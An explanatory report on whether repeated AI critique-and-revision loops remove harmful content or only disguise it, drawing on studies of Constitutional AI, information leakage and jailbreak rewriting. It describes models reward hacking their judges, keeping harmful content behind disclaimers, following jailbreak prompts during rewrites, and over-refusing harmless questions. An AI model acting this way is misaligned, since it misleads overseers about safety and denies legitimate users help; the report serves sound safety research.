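# Does Repeated Critique and Revision Remove Harmful Content or Only Disguise It?

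## The generate, critique and rewrite loop

The first answer from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is often not the best the model can produce, and sometimes it is harmful. It may insult somebody, explain how to do something dangerous, or reveal private information. A common remedy is a loop in which a model writes a draft, a model criticises it, and a model rewrites it to address the criticism. The cycle repeats until the critic finds no more problems or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds. Developers use such loops both to train models and to check what models write before anyone reads it.

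Revision can only fix what the critic flags. A rewrite may pass the critic because the harmful content is gone, or because it remains in a form that the critic does not flag. Any safety method that relies on the loop depends on rewrites usually removing the content.

### The loop as an algorithm

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the loop down for everyday tasks such as improving code and dialogue. It has three roles: a generator that writes the draft, a critic that judges it, and a reviser that rewrites it. Let x be the request, yₜ the text after t rewrites, cₜ the critique of that text, and T the maximum number of rewrites. In a general form, the loop runs as follows:

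1. The generator writes a draft, y₀ = G(x).
2. The critic judges the current text, cₜ = C(x, yₜ).
3. If cₜ is a pass, or if t = T, the loop stops and returns yₜ.
4. Otherwise the reviser writes yₜ₊₁ = R(x, yₜ, cₜ), and the loop returns to step 2.

A round is one critique followed by one rewrite. The loop ends at step 3, either because the critic approves the text or because the rounds run out. In the second case, the output is the latest version, without the critic's approval.

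*Self-Refine* uses one model to generate, critique and rewrite, with a different prompt for each role. It runs for at most four rounds, and the reviser's prompt contains every earlier draft and critique. Other designs give each role much less context. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critic's prompt contains a written principle and the answer, but not the original request. The reviser then gets the request, the answer and the critique, with an instruction to improve the answer using only that critique. Little in this prompt would lead the reviser to change a sentence the critic overlooked.

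The context that the author and judge share also affects how far to trust the judge's verdict. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge's scores diverged from human graders' scores when both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the numbers differed.

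Some versions drop parts of the loop. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model drafts an answer and scores it from 1 to 5 against each of a list of principles. The model rewrites the answer only if some score falls below 3, and the system returns the rewrite without scoring it again. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same group, trains a model to produce the draft, critique and final answer in a single output. A larger model, GPT-4.1, wrote the critiques, the revisions and the decisions to keep or revise each draft for the first training examples.

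Developers use the loop for four main purposes. The first is making training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its predecessor's revised answers, and Fortune (2026) describes self-critique and revision as part of how Anthropic trains Claude. The second is checking answers before release. *Reflect* does this, and so does *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026), which uses a commercial scorer and allows up to three rewrites. The third is softening abusive text, for which *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a toxicity detector as the critic. The fourth is removing private facts. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) used one model to guess facts about the writer and another to edit out the clues. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) calls this design the prevailing paradigm for anonymizing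 text.

### Where the harm sits

These uses target different kinds of harm. An insult does its harm through its wording, so changing the wording removes the harm. In one example from Park and colleagues, an obscene version of "you are an idiot" becomes "You're being really thoughtless!" The target still learns that the speaker is annoyed, but the abuse is gone.

Instructions are different because their harm comes from what a reader can do after reading them, and a polite version of a procedure is as easy to follow as a rude one. This report uses "hazardous information" to mean content that is harmful because of what a reader can learn or do with it, whatever its tone. In a harmless example from Madaan and colleagues, "Send me the data ASAP" becomes a courteous note asking a colleague called Ashley for the data at her earliest convenience. The rewrite changes the tone but not the request,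 so it would not have helped if the request itself had been the problem.

Text can also do harm through what a reader can infer from it. Staab and colleagues quote an online comment whose writer finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and walked by to see it live after final exams. The comment names no place, so a tool that deletes place names would leave it unchanged. But a reader who remembers the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, where a dancer in a shark costume became famous, can work out that the writer lived in Glendale. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial tool for removing identifiers on patient profiles from medical exam questions, and found that 74% of the information could still be inferred. Their test assumed an attacker who already knew a few facts about each patient. That assumption favours the attacker, though neighbours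 or colleagues could know such facts.

The boundaries are not perfectly clear. In another example from *AEGIS*, the Chinese sentence for "Disabled people are a burden to society" becomes "Disabled people are a part of society." The harm in the original lies in its claim, not in a swearword that could be softened, and the system replaced that claim with a different one.

That rewrite also failed one of the system's two goals. The *AEGIS* reviser is prompted to check whether all toxicity is gone and whether the original meaning survives, and the loop stops early only if the text meets a threshold on both toxicity and similarity to the original. These goals are reasonably compatible for insults, but they conflict for hazardous information, because a rewrite that fully preserves the meaning also preserves the harm. Applying the same stopping rule to dangerous instructions would therefore favor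 rewrites that keep the dangerous content.

Even without such a rule, rewriting may lean towards keeping content. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly revises a draft, the text settles quickly, becoming clearer and better styled while keeping its technical meaning. This is only an analogy for harmful text, since improving a draft is a different task from removing something from it, but it does show that a text can stop changing without losing its content.

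### What the rewrite can turn out to be

Suppose a draft gives useful advice on maintaining a building's alarm but also discloses the alarm's four-digit code. The critique is meant to keep the code out of the rewrite.

A rewrite counts as removal if it keeps the advice and a reader can no longer get the code from the text. It counts as partial reduction if, for example, two of the four digits remain, which leaves an intruder with 100 possible codes instead of 10,000. It counts as replacement if the system discards the answer and returns a refusal or an answer to a different question. It counts as laundering if the critic passes the rewrite but a reader can still recover or use the code.

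The same text can be both partially reduced and laundered, because partial reduction describes how much harm is left, and laundering means that a check has approved the text despite that harm. If the critic passes the version with two digits left, the rewrite has reduced the harm and laundered what remains. A text that reaches the round limit with the critic still objecting is not laundered, however harmful it is, because the failure is on record. In a loop with no pass test, such as the fixed series of revisions in *Constitutional AI*, a text can count as laundered only once a later check approves it.

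Replacing the whole draft gets rid of harmful content about as reliably as removing only the harmful part, so the two are easy to confuse. In the worked example from Bai and colleagues, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the draft recommends an (invented) app. The revision replaces the entire draft with a statement that this is an invasion of privacy and advice against it. Nothing useful is lost in this case. With a dual-use request, one that has both legitimate and harmful uses and no clear intent behind it, a person with a good reason for asking also loses the legitimate part of the answer.

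### Why a pass does not settle it

Texts of all four kinds can score well with a critic, so we can't tell from a good score which kind a text is.

The nearest formal treatment is *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026). It studies a system that samples N answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer that a second model rates highest for quality. "Safety hacking" occurs when the returned answer is unsafe even though the safety model accepted it. Returning no answer does not count as safety hacking, just as a refusal does not count as laundering.

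Their mathematics shows that an accurate filter alone gives little assurance of safety. Suppose 1% of sampled answers are unsafe, pass the filter, and outscore every safe answer that passes. With N samples, the chance that at least one of these answers is sampled, and therefore selected, is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or about 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. The calculation requires independent samples, and Wachi and colleagues exclude stepwise procedures, so these percentages do not apply to a loop in which each rewrite builds on the last. The division into A and B still applies, and a critic that sees only "accepted" cannot tell which set a text came from.

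In *RAIL Guard*, Verma and colleagues took 426 answers that had scored below 7 out of 10 on their own scale, which covers fairness, privacy, transparency and other qualities besides safety. Rewriting with a dedicated model brought 96.9% of them up to the threshold, compared with 49.1% for discarding the answer and trying again. But the same scorer guided the rewrites and counted the successes. A separate judge rated usefulness, and the average fell from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. When the original model did the rewriting, only 60.3% reached the threshold, but usefulness held up and the new texts stayed closer in meaning to the old ones. Some of the 96.9% may therefore have passed because the dedicated model replaced the answer instead of repairing it. The pass rate doesn't show how many were replaced, or how many still contain harmful content in disguised form.

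A critic can also pass nearly everything. On the mathematics problems in *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT said everything looked good in 94% of cases, although it solved only 74.8% of the problems without the loop. If both figures cover the same problems, the critic passed a wrong first answer on at least 19% of them. The loop raised the score by 0.2 points, compared with more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong. The same arithmetic applies to hazardous information, where a critic that passes more drafts than are safe must have passed some unsafe ones.

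To tell whether a rewrite removed the harmful content or only disguised it, someone has to compare it with the draft and check what a reader can still learn from the rewrite. This requires a held-out judge, a person or model that scores the result but took no part in the loop.

### Laundering without a launderer

Here, "launder" doesn't imply an intent to deceive, as it does in finance. A loop can launder text even if no model in it represents the critic's weak spots, because the stop rule accepts any draft the critic doesn't flag, including those whose harmful content the critic misses.

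A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each rewrite of a harmful draft has a 30% chance of removing the harm and passing, a 10% chance of keeping the harm and passing, and a 60% chance of failing and being rewritten again. After one round, 10% of the texts are laundered, meaning that they have passed with the harm intact. After four rounds, 87% have passed, and laundered texts make up 22% of the total. That share grows even though the reviser's odds stay the same, because the loop retries the texts that the critic catches and releases the ones it misses. Real rewrites are not independent draws, and the odds surely change from round to round, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

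Wahi (2026) makes the same point about optimization in general in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, arguing that favouring high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system's behaviour on the evaluator's mistakes. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. In one production system that Wahi describes, changing a prompt raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at its actual job, identifying defects, did not change. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise notes that qualities an evaluation leaves out can stay neglected even without a malicious agent.

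Researchers disagree about whether this is avoidable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as the inevitable result of optimizing against a compressed stand-in for the real goal. Wahi, who builds on the same theory, disagrees. For example, a critic that overrates every text by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring text does no damage. In a loop with a pass mark, however, such a critic will pass texts that a stricter one would have sent back. In either case, an imperfect critic leads to laundering only if its errors fall on texts that the reviser actually writes, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

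## Measuring whether information has been removed

An evaluator can test whether a rewrite has removed harmful content by comparing what a reader can work out before and after seeing the rewritten text. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) expresses this comparison as a number called impermissible information leakage.

### Scoring a text by what a reader learns

The measure needs a question whose answer the system should withhold, and a reader who is unsure of that answer. Let p(before) be the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer before reading the text, and p(after) the probability afterwards. Then:

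leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the factor by which the text multiplied the reader's belief in the answer. If the text did not change this belief, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The p(after) in front scales the score by the reader's final confidence. Without it, a text that raises a reader's belief from 0.1% to 0.9% would score the same as one that raises it from 10% to 90%, because both multiply belief by nine. But a reader at 0.9% still has almost nothing to act on. With the weight, the two texts score 0.02 and 1.98 nats.

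As a harmless example, suppose a blogger lives in one of four cities, and a reader who knows this initially thinks each is equally likely. The original post gives strong clues about which city it is. A reviser then rewrites the post until the critic passes it.

| What the reader has seen | Belief in the true city | Leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0 |
| The original post | 0.95 | 1.27 |
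| The rewrite that the critic passed | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| A rewrite with every clue removed | 0.25 | 0 |

About 41% of the leakage remains after the critic's pass. In the terms used earlier, the rewrite is a partial reduction, and the remaining leakage is laundered.

A safe/unsafe label would fit the original post and the fully cleaned one, but neither label would show that a reader of the passed rewrite is now 60% sure. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a comparison of ways to score harmfulness, notes that many studies use such binary labels, though more recent ones also consider whether the answer is relevant and useful to the person asking. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) separates tone from content by scoring how specific and actionable any harmful detail is, since an answer can sound cautious and still help someone cause harm. The paper warns that a good score on its rubric doesn't certify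 that no information leaked.

To get beliefs for the formula, Glukhov and colleagues used small language models as readers and had them answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. They treated the probability that a model gave to each option as its belief in that option. They skipped questions on which the model was already confident, because a reader who knows the answer can learn little more.

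Under this formula, a rewrite that misleads the reader can score slightly better than one that removes every clue. If the reader's belief in the true city falls to 0.05, for example, the leakage is −0.08 nats. Glukhov and colleagues accept this because they are concerned only with whether the reader becomes more confident in a forbidden answer. A misleading rewrite is less acceptable for anyone who asked in good faith, so a rewrite with low leakage also needs to be checked for accuracy.

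### Whether a rewrite can add information

If a reviser knows a secret only through the draft, the rewrite cannot carry more information about the secret than the draft did. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which uses mutual information, the average amount that seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Writing mutual information as I, the theorem gives I(S; y₁) ≤ I(S; y₀), where S is the secret, y₀ is the draft and y₁ is the rewrite.

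The proof splits the total information about S in the two texts in two ways. The total equals the information in the draft plus whatever the rewrite adds for someone who has seen the draft. The rewrite adds nothing, because the reviser made it from the draft alone. The total also equals the information in the rewrite plus whatever the draft adds for someone who has seen the rewrite, which can't be negative. So the draft contains at least as much information about S as the rewrite. Glukhov and colleagues prove the same inequality for their own measure, averaged over the texts a reader might see.

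Removing private facts usually meets the theorem's condition. A model that edits the comment about the left shark presumably has no prior information about its writer. Its knowledge of the Super Bowl helps it spot the clue, but doesn't include where the writer lived.

Even then, the theorem gives only an upper bound on leakage. A polite paraphrase that keeps every fact satisfies the inequality, with both sides equal. Leakage can also rise between rounds. The reviser in *Self-Refine* sees all the earlier drafts, so a detail removed in the first rewrite can return in the second. The upper bound in such a loop is therefore the leakage of the first draft, not of the latest one.

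The condition usually does not hold at all for hazardous information. A model that writes a dangerous draft has generally learned the dangerous facts in training, so they are stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. When the same model revises the draft, it can draw on those facts from its weights as well as from the draft. In any round, it can restore what an earlier round removed or add detail that no draft contained.

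There is some evidence that models add harmful detail without being asked. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares the severity of 1,250 prompts with that of the answers. In 40 cases the answer was more harmful than the prompt, and 32 of those prompts were harmless. One of the two recurring causes was unrequested elaboration. Most answers (61%) were less harmful than their prompts. These were first answers, not rewrites, so a reviser working from a critique might add harmful detail more or less often.

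A secret can also affect a text that never mentions it. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN, told it to keep the PIN secret, and then requested lists of random integers. From a single list, they could tell which of four PINs the model had been given, if any, with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. A model revising a harmful draft similarly has material in its prompt that it should keep out of its output. But the experiment used lists of numbers and required access to the model's probabilities, so the analogy to an ordinary person reading revised prose is distant.

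### Clearer text and limited readers

Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could learn, but real readers have limited skill. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so in the standard theory it carries as much information as the plain text, even though a real person would learn something only from the plain text.

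Their alternative fixes a set V of prediction methods that the reader can use. Usable information is the improvement in the reader's best predictions once the text is available:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the text, Y is what the reader wants to know, and H_V is the smallest average error (measured as surprise at the true answer) that any method in V can achieve. Processing the text can increase the amount of usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing makes existing information easier to use without creating new information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues more broadly that computation can create information for observers with limited computing power.

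A reviser could add no facts and still teach a novice more than the draft did, for example by putting muddled steps in order. An expert who understood the draft would gain nothing from the change. This matters for critique loops because they usually make ordinary text clearer.

In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) measured how much readers learn from different versions of the same harmless material. Thirty science and engineering undergraduates answered six questions on each research topic, read a text about it, and answered the questions again without looking back. The median gain was about 60 percentage points for news articles and 50 for the original abstracts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers learned much less from short social media posts. Professional journalists wrote the articles, which also took longer to read, so the study doesn't isolate the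 effect of clearer wording. But it shows that readers can learn about as much from a text in quite different language as from the original.

### Limits on leakage across several outputs

A user may see several versions of an answer, or answers to several requests. Glukhov and colleagues found that answers can each pass a filter and still together reveal what the filter was meant to withhold.

They therefore define a safety condition, information censorship, that limits total leakage. A system meets it for a single output if the expected leakage stays below a limit ε, whatever the user asks and whatever the reader believed beforehand, within an assumed set of prior beliefs. For k outputs they prove that:

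total expected leakage ≤ kε + D

The term D measures how much the outputs depend on one another once the withheld answer is fixed. It is zero if the outputs are independent or fully determined given that answer. The theorem also assumes that the system handles each output without access to what it released before.

In a critique loop, successive drafts share most of their wording, so D is likely to be large even when a reader would learn almost nothing new from a second, nearly identical draft. The bound still holds in that case, but it is too loose to be of much use.

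The theorem also concerns averages. Suppose one rewrite of the blog post reveals only that the author's city is on the coast, another reveals only that it is in the north, and just one of the four cities is both. Either rewrite raises belief in the true city from 0.25 to 0.50, a leakage of 0.35 nats. Together they raise it to 1, a leakage of 1.39 nats, which is twice the sum of the separate scores. The theorem avoids this by averaging over every text the reader thought possible, including texts that would have ruled out the true city. The averages are 0.17 nats for one rewrite and 0.35 for both, so they add up. For particular truthful texts, like these two, adding the separate scores can badly understate the total.

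### What a guarantee costs

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a system that meets the condition. It returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe string, such as a blank. Setting t to ε divided by the worst-case leakage of a single answer keeps the expected leakage below ε. If the worst answer leaks 1.27 nats and the limit ε is 0.127 nats, t is 0.1 and the system releases one answer in ten.

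If blanks are worthless to people with legitimate reasons for asking, those people keep only 10% of the original benefit. The protection is also an average, since one reader in ten receives the answer and learns everything in it. The worst case is taken over every possible request, so a developer would have to estimate it for a real model.

A reviser can in principle do better by deleting the harmful part of every answer instead of blanking most answers. But a second theorem limits any system that meets the condition, including one that revises. It treats usefulness as the amount that a legitimate user learns, and caps this at the sum of three quantities:

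- the limit ε itself;
- whatever would still be uncertain about the user's question to somebody who knew the withheld answer;
- whatever the text teaches about permissible answers to the harmful question.

The cap therefore restricts useful help only when the useful knowledge and the harmful knowledge overlap. Somebody who knew the code to a building's alarm would still have nearly everything to learn about maintaining it, so withholding the code takes little away from a legitimate user who wants maintenance advice. When a dual-use request concerns a fact that would help both a researcher and an attacker, limiting what the attacker can learn also limits what the researcher can learn, however the response is worded.

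### How the result depends on the reader

The same post can leak different amounts to different people, depending on what they already believe. The original post leaks 0.05 nats to a reader who was already 90% sure of the city, but 4.33 nats to one who began with a hundred equally likely cities. This is reasonable for a measure of added risk, since telling people what they already know adds little. But a developer rarely knows who will read a text. Information censorship deals with this by taking the worst case over a set of prior beliefs, though someone still has to choose the set.

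The 41% in the four-cities example also depends on the formula. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) had an adversary model question an assistant to uncover a private fact. The adversary's goal was a large enough rise in belief, calculated as belief after minus belief before. By that measure, half of the leakage in the example remains after the critic's pass, because belief rises by 0.35 instead of 0.70. Without the weight p(after), the original formula would give 66%. Under all three formulas, the rewrite still leaks some information but less than the original. However, percentages from studies that use different formulas can't be compared.

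A bigger problem is that a weak reader understates leakage. If the reader misses a clue, p(after) stays close to p(before), and the text appears clean. In the audit by Das and colleagues, replacing an 8-billion-parameter adversary model with a 70-billion-parameter one nearly doubled the probability of a leak. The adversary conducted the conversation as well as reading it, so better reading explains only part of that increase.

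Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, compared readers more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote routine messages with private facts about a user, such as health conditions, in its context. A general-purpose model that judged only what the text stated or implied detected the facts barely better than chance, with an advantage of 0.058 (the share of true cases it caught minus its rate of false alarms). A reader trained on Opus's outputs reached 0.319. Much of the gap arose because the trained reader answered yes more readily. At the same low rate of false alarms, it caught 14.0% of the true cases and the general judge caught 8.2%. This gap is smaller, but it still means that one reader may detect private facts in a text that looks clean to another.

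The strongest available model may also be a poor reader for hazardous information, because it may be able to answer from its training alone. In that case p(before) is close to 1, and even a fully dangerous text appears to leak nothing. Soós and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they tried to replace students with simulated readers. A language model given a plain prompt was far too accurate and never gave "I don't know" as an answer. Even after they tuned the simulation to match the students' answers, it started with more knowledge than the students. The test needs a reader that draws inferences well but can't answer without the text, and such a reader may be hard to find.

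Comparing messages with a control text is one way around the difficulty. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had AI assistants write routine messages, such as hotel bookings, for invented users. Some of the assistants' memories included records pointing to a sensitive fact, such as diabetes. A separate model then read each message and tried to infer private facts about the sender. The researchers took its success rate on messages written with the sensitive records and subtracted its rate on messages written without them, so that lucky guesses and background knowledge didn't count as leakage.

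When instructed to share only necessary details, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive fact, but the reader's top guess was still right 21 percentage points more often than in the control. One message might request a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without mentioning diabetes. A check that searched only for the name of the condition would have found no leaks. Huang and colleagues counted a case as a leak if any of five messages gave the fact away, so the rate for a single message would be lower.

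### From knowing to doing

Most hazardous information is more complex than a single fact with four possible answers. A procedure, for example, has many parts, some of them public, and a reader has to put them together and carry them out. Researchers who study this usually use the term "uplift" for how much better people perform with a model's help than without it. This comparison has the same form as the previous one, but uses performance instead of belief.

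*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) uses public knowledge as the baseline. Its system splits an answer into technical claims, searches for each one, and scores the answer's "net-new risk" based on how easy each claim is to find and how hard it would be to combine with the others. The rating for combining matters because an answer made entirely of public facts may still save a reader the work of assembling them, and a rewrite that organizes them better could raise that risk without adding a claim. Three specialists who scored answers by hand agreed more closely on net-new risk (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on a single overall rating of harmfulness (0.57). An explicit baseline therefore seems to make the judgment more consistent.

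Other studies test people directly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. People too can fail to use information that is available to them, so a test on novices may understate what a more skilled user would gain.

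Better answers from a language model don't always lead to better results in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial with 153 novices. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. A pooled analysis estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind current ones.

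These trials test long conversations with models rather than single texts, and none compares a draft with its rewrite. The design of *KnowledgeGain* would suit that comparison better. An evaluator could write questions from the harmful draft, then give them to people who had read only the rewrite and to similar people who had read neither. If capable readers of the rewrite did no better than the others, that would be good evidence of removal, at least for the content the questions covered. If they did better, the rewrite still conveyed some of that content, though the laboratory trial is a reason not to assume they could act on it.

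## What happens to harmful answers over successive revisions

In the best-known experiment on repeated revision, published in 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a language model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers four times. They wanted the rewrites as training data, so they checked whether the answers looked less harmful but did not test what readers could still learn from them. Later studies have mostly done the same.

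### Constitutional AI's four rounds

Crowdworkers had rewarded an earlier Anthropic assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests, so it often refused to discuss controversial questions, and a single objectionable question could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. In response, Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would turn down harmful requests and explain why. They also wanted to train it without any human labels showing which answers were harmful.

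The experiment started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so its answers to harmful requests were usually harmful. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 prompts while trying to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and a language model wrote another 140,335. For each of these 182,831 prompts, the helpful model wrote an answer, then critiqued and rewrote it four times, producing about 731,000 rewrites.

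At each step the system randomly drew one of 16 principles, each consisting of an instruction for the critique and another for the revision. Many of the principles were near-duplicates about harm in general, and others targeted a particular kind of harm. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

The wifi example mentioned earlier shows one full round. After the model drafts an answer, the system tells it to identify ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes that hacking into somebody's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The system then tells it to remove all such content, and the model writes a revision that advises against the hacking and adds that the user could end up in legal trouble. The system puts this revision after the user's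 question, as if it had been the first answer, and the next round can begin.

The critique condemns what the user wants to do but never mentions the app that the draft recommended. A revision that addressed only that point could have kept the recommendation and put a warning before it. The app disappears only because the model replaces the whole draft, although it was instructed to remove harmful content.

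A longer example shows all four rounds of revision for a question about shoplifting. The draft gives practical advice. The first revision removes all of it, calls stealing unethical and illegal, and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this answer "perfect", but the procedure has no way to accept an answer unchanged, so the model rewrites it anyway and adds a few words about the cost of groceries. The third critique calls for stronger condemnation, and the third revision ends with a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nothing in the question suggests a child, and the fourth revision removes the legal language. The three rounds after the first only adjust the tone, since the shoplifting advice is already gone.

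### What the scores can show

Bai and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they read samples. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions sometimes improved an answer further, but the improvement was less obvious.

The researchers scored the answers with preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A model trained on judgments of harmlessness gave higher scores after every revision, while one trained on judgments of helpfulness gave lower scores.

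The critiques and rewrites didn't use these preference models, so their scores are a held-out measure. Still, the steady rise doesn't prove that every round removed more harm. Bai and colleagues warned that preference-model scores become less calibrated at high values, where the later revisions fall. The human comparisons also came from the period when crowdworkers favoured evasive answers, and the researchers suspected that this had trained some of their preference models to reward evasiveness. A rewrite could then score higher by saying less, even if the previous version was already harmless.

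The fall in helpfulness may be better evidence that revision removes harmful content. The most helpful answer to somebody who wants to break into a neighbour's wifi is the harmful one, and Bai and colleagues note that helpfulness and harmfulness tend to rise together for this reason. If the revisions had only reworded the harmful content, the helpfulness score should have stayed fairly steady, so the fall suggests that they removed some content. But the score doesn't show whether that content was harmful or useful, and it may have fallen simply because raters dislike being lectured.

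The critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and had the model revise its answer directly, harmlessness scores were lower for small models but barely changed for large ones. Using more principles made no clear difference to the scores.

This is probably because the revision instruction already lists the kinds of harm to remove, so the reviser can catch problems that the critique missed. An incomplete critique matters less in Constitutional AI than in a design like *Beyond Preferences*, where the reviser has to work from the critique alone. But Constitutional AI uses the same model for both roles, so harm that the model can't recognise at all is likely to remain after both steps.

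### Editing, replacing and refusing

A reviser can edit the draft, replace it with a different answer, or refuse. In the earlier alarm example, an edit would delete the code and keep the maintenance advice, while a replacement might cover how to choose a secure code.

Editing can leave the most harmful content behind because everything the reviser doesn't change stays in the text. If the model replaces the draft instead, nothing from it survives unless the model writes it again. The model may know the harmful facts from training and could repeat them, but that would take a new mistake. A short refusal has hardly any room for harmful content, but legitimate users lose the most help with a refusal, less with a replacement, and the least with an edit.

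Replacing an answer can remove harmless material too. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated Anthropic's procedure with the small open model Llama 3-8B. In one example, a user asks which bank robbers in history were most effective and got away with it, and the draft begins a list with John Dillinger. According to the critique, nothing in the answer is offensive, but the question seems to express admiration for criminals. The revision replaces the list, which probably contained nothing dangerous, with an explanation that bank robbery is never justified.

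Zhang trained a model on revisions like this one and then on AI preferences. Attacks using a standard set of harmful requests succeeded 42% of the time against this model, compared with 71% for the baseline. Its average score on a general test of conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Zhang doesn't name the judge that decided which attacks had succeeded. The figures also describe the trained model, so they don't measure what any particular revision left in the text.

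The clearest evidence that harmful content can remain after revision comes from Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*. They took four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and suppressed their tendency to refuse, so that any improvement would come from self-critique. Each model answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them once. The two models built on Llama improved most, and one of them produced no harmful revisions in several categories of request.

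The failures followed two patterns. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 mostly failed to detect the harm, and some critiques even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama-3.1 often detected the harm but kept the harmful content and added warnings, although its instructions were to refuse if the question itself was harmful. Adding a warning doesn't reduce what a reader can learn from the answer, so its score on the leakage measure would stay about the same.

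The evaluation counted these answers as harmful, so revision had not disguised them, but a judge that treated a warning as a sign of safety would have passed them. Chacón Menke and Phan don't name their judge, and they classified each answer only as harmful or not, without measuring how much information remained.

Two other studies also describe answers that keep harmful content and add a disclaimer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), a study of models that reason before answering, has a named category for cases where the model recognises a dangerous request but answers it with a disclaimer. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o edit unsafe answers to make them safe. Some edits removed the dangerous items and others cut the specifics, but some kept the content and added a line calling it a fictional scenario.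 Neither study tested repeated critique and revision, so they don't show whether a second round would have caught the problem.

### Rewriting until a classifier passes the answer

*Break the Breakout* (Kim, Yuk and Cho, 2024) comes closest to a round-by-round record of harm. The researchers collected 619 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to bypass a model's safety training, and generated 2,623 answers from each of three open models with about 7 billion parameters. A separate classifier, the "cost model", labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. Only the harmful answers entered the loop, where the model described what was wrong with its answer and rewrote it. The loop stopped as soon as the cost model labelled the answer harmless.

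The rewriting prompt instructed the model to begin with a refusal, explain the risks and offer a harmless alternative, so this design was meant to replace harmful answers. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model still classified as harmful.

| Model | Before revision | After 1 rewrite | After 2 | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 79.7% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
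| Starling-7B | 74.1% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The third model, Llama-2, had more safety training. It started at 11.9% and reached zero after one rewrite.

For Zephyr and Starling, the first rewrite accounts for at least 95% of the total improvement. The earlier toy calculation kept the reviser's odds of success the same in every round, but here they fell quickly because the easy cases passed early. Zephyr's first rewrite turned about 93% of the harmful answers into ones that passed. The second did so for 45% of those that remained, and the fourth for only about 10%.

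Most failures happened during the rewriting, not the critique. The model would correctly describe the problem but then follow the original jailbreak prompt again when it wrote the new answer, so better critiques would not have helped much. Presenting the prompt and the draft as quoted data, so that the model treated them as material to work on, cut Zephyr's failure rate after one rewrite from 5.3% to 1.8%.

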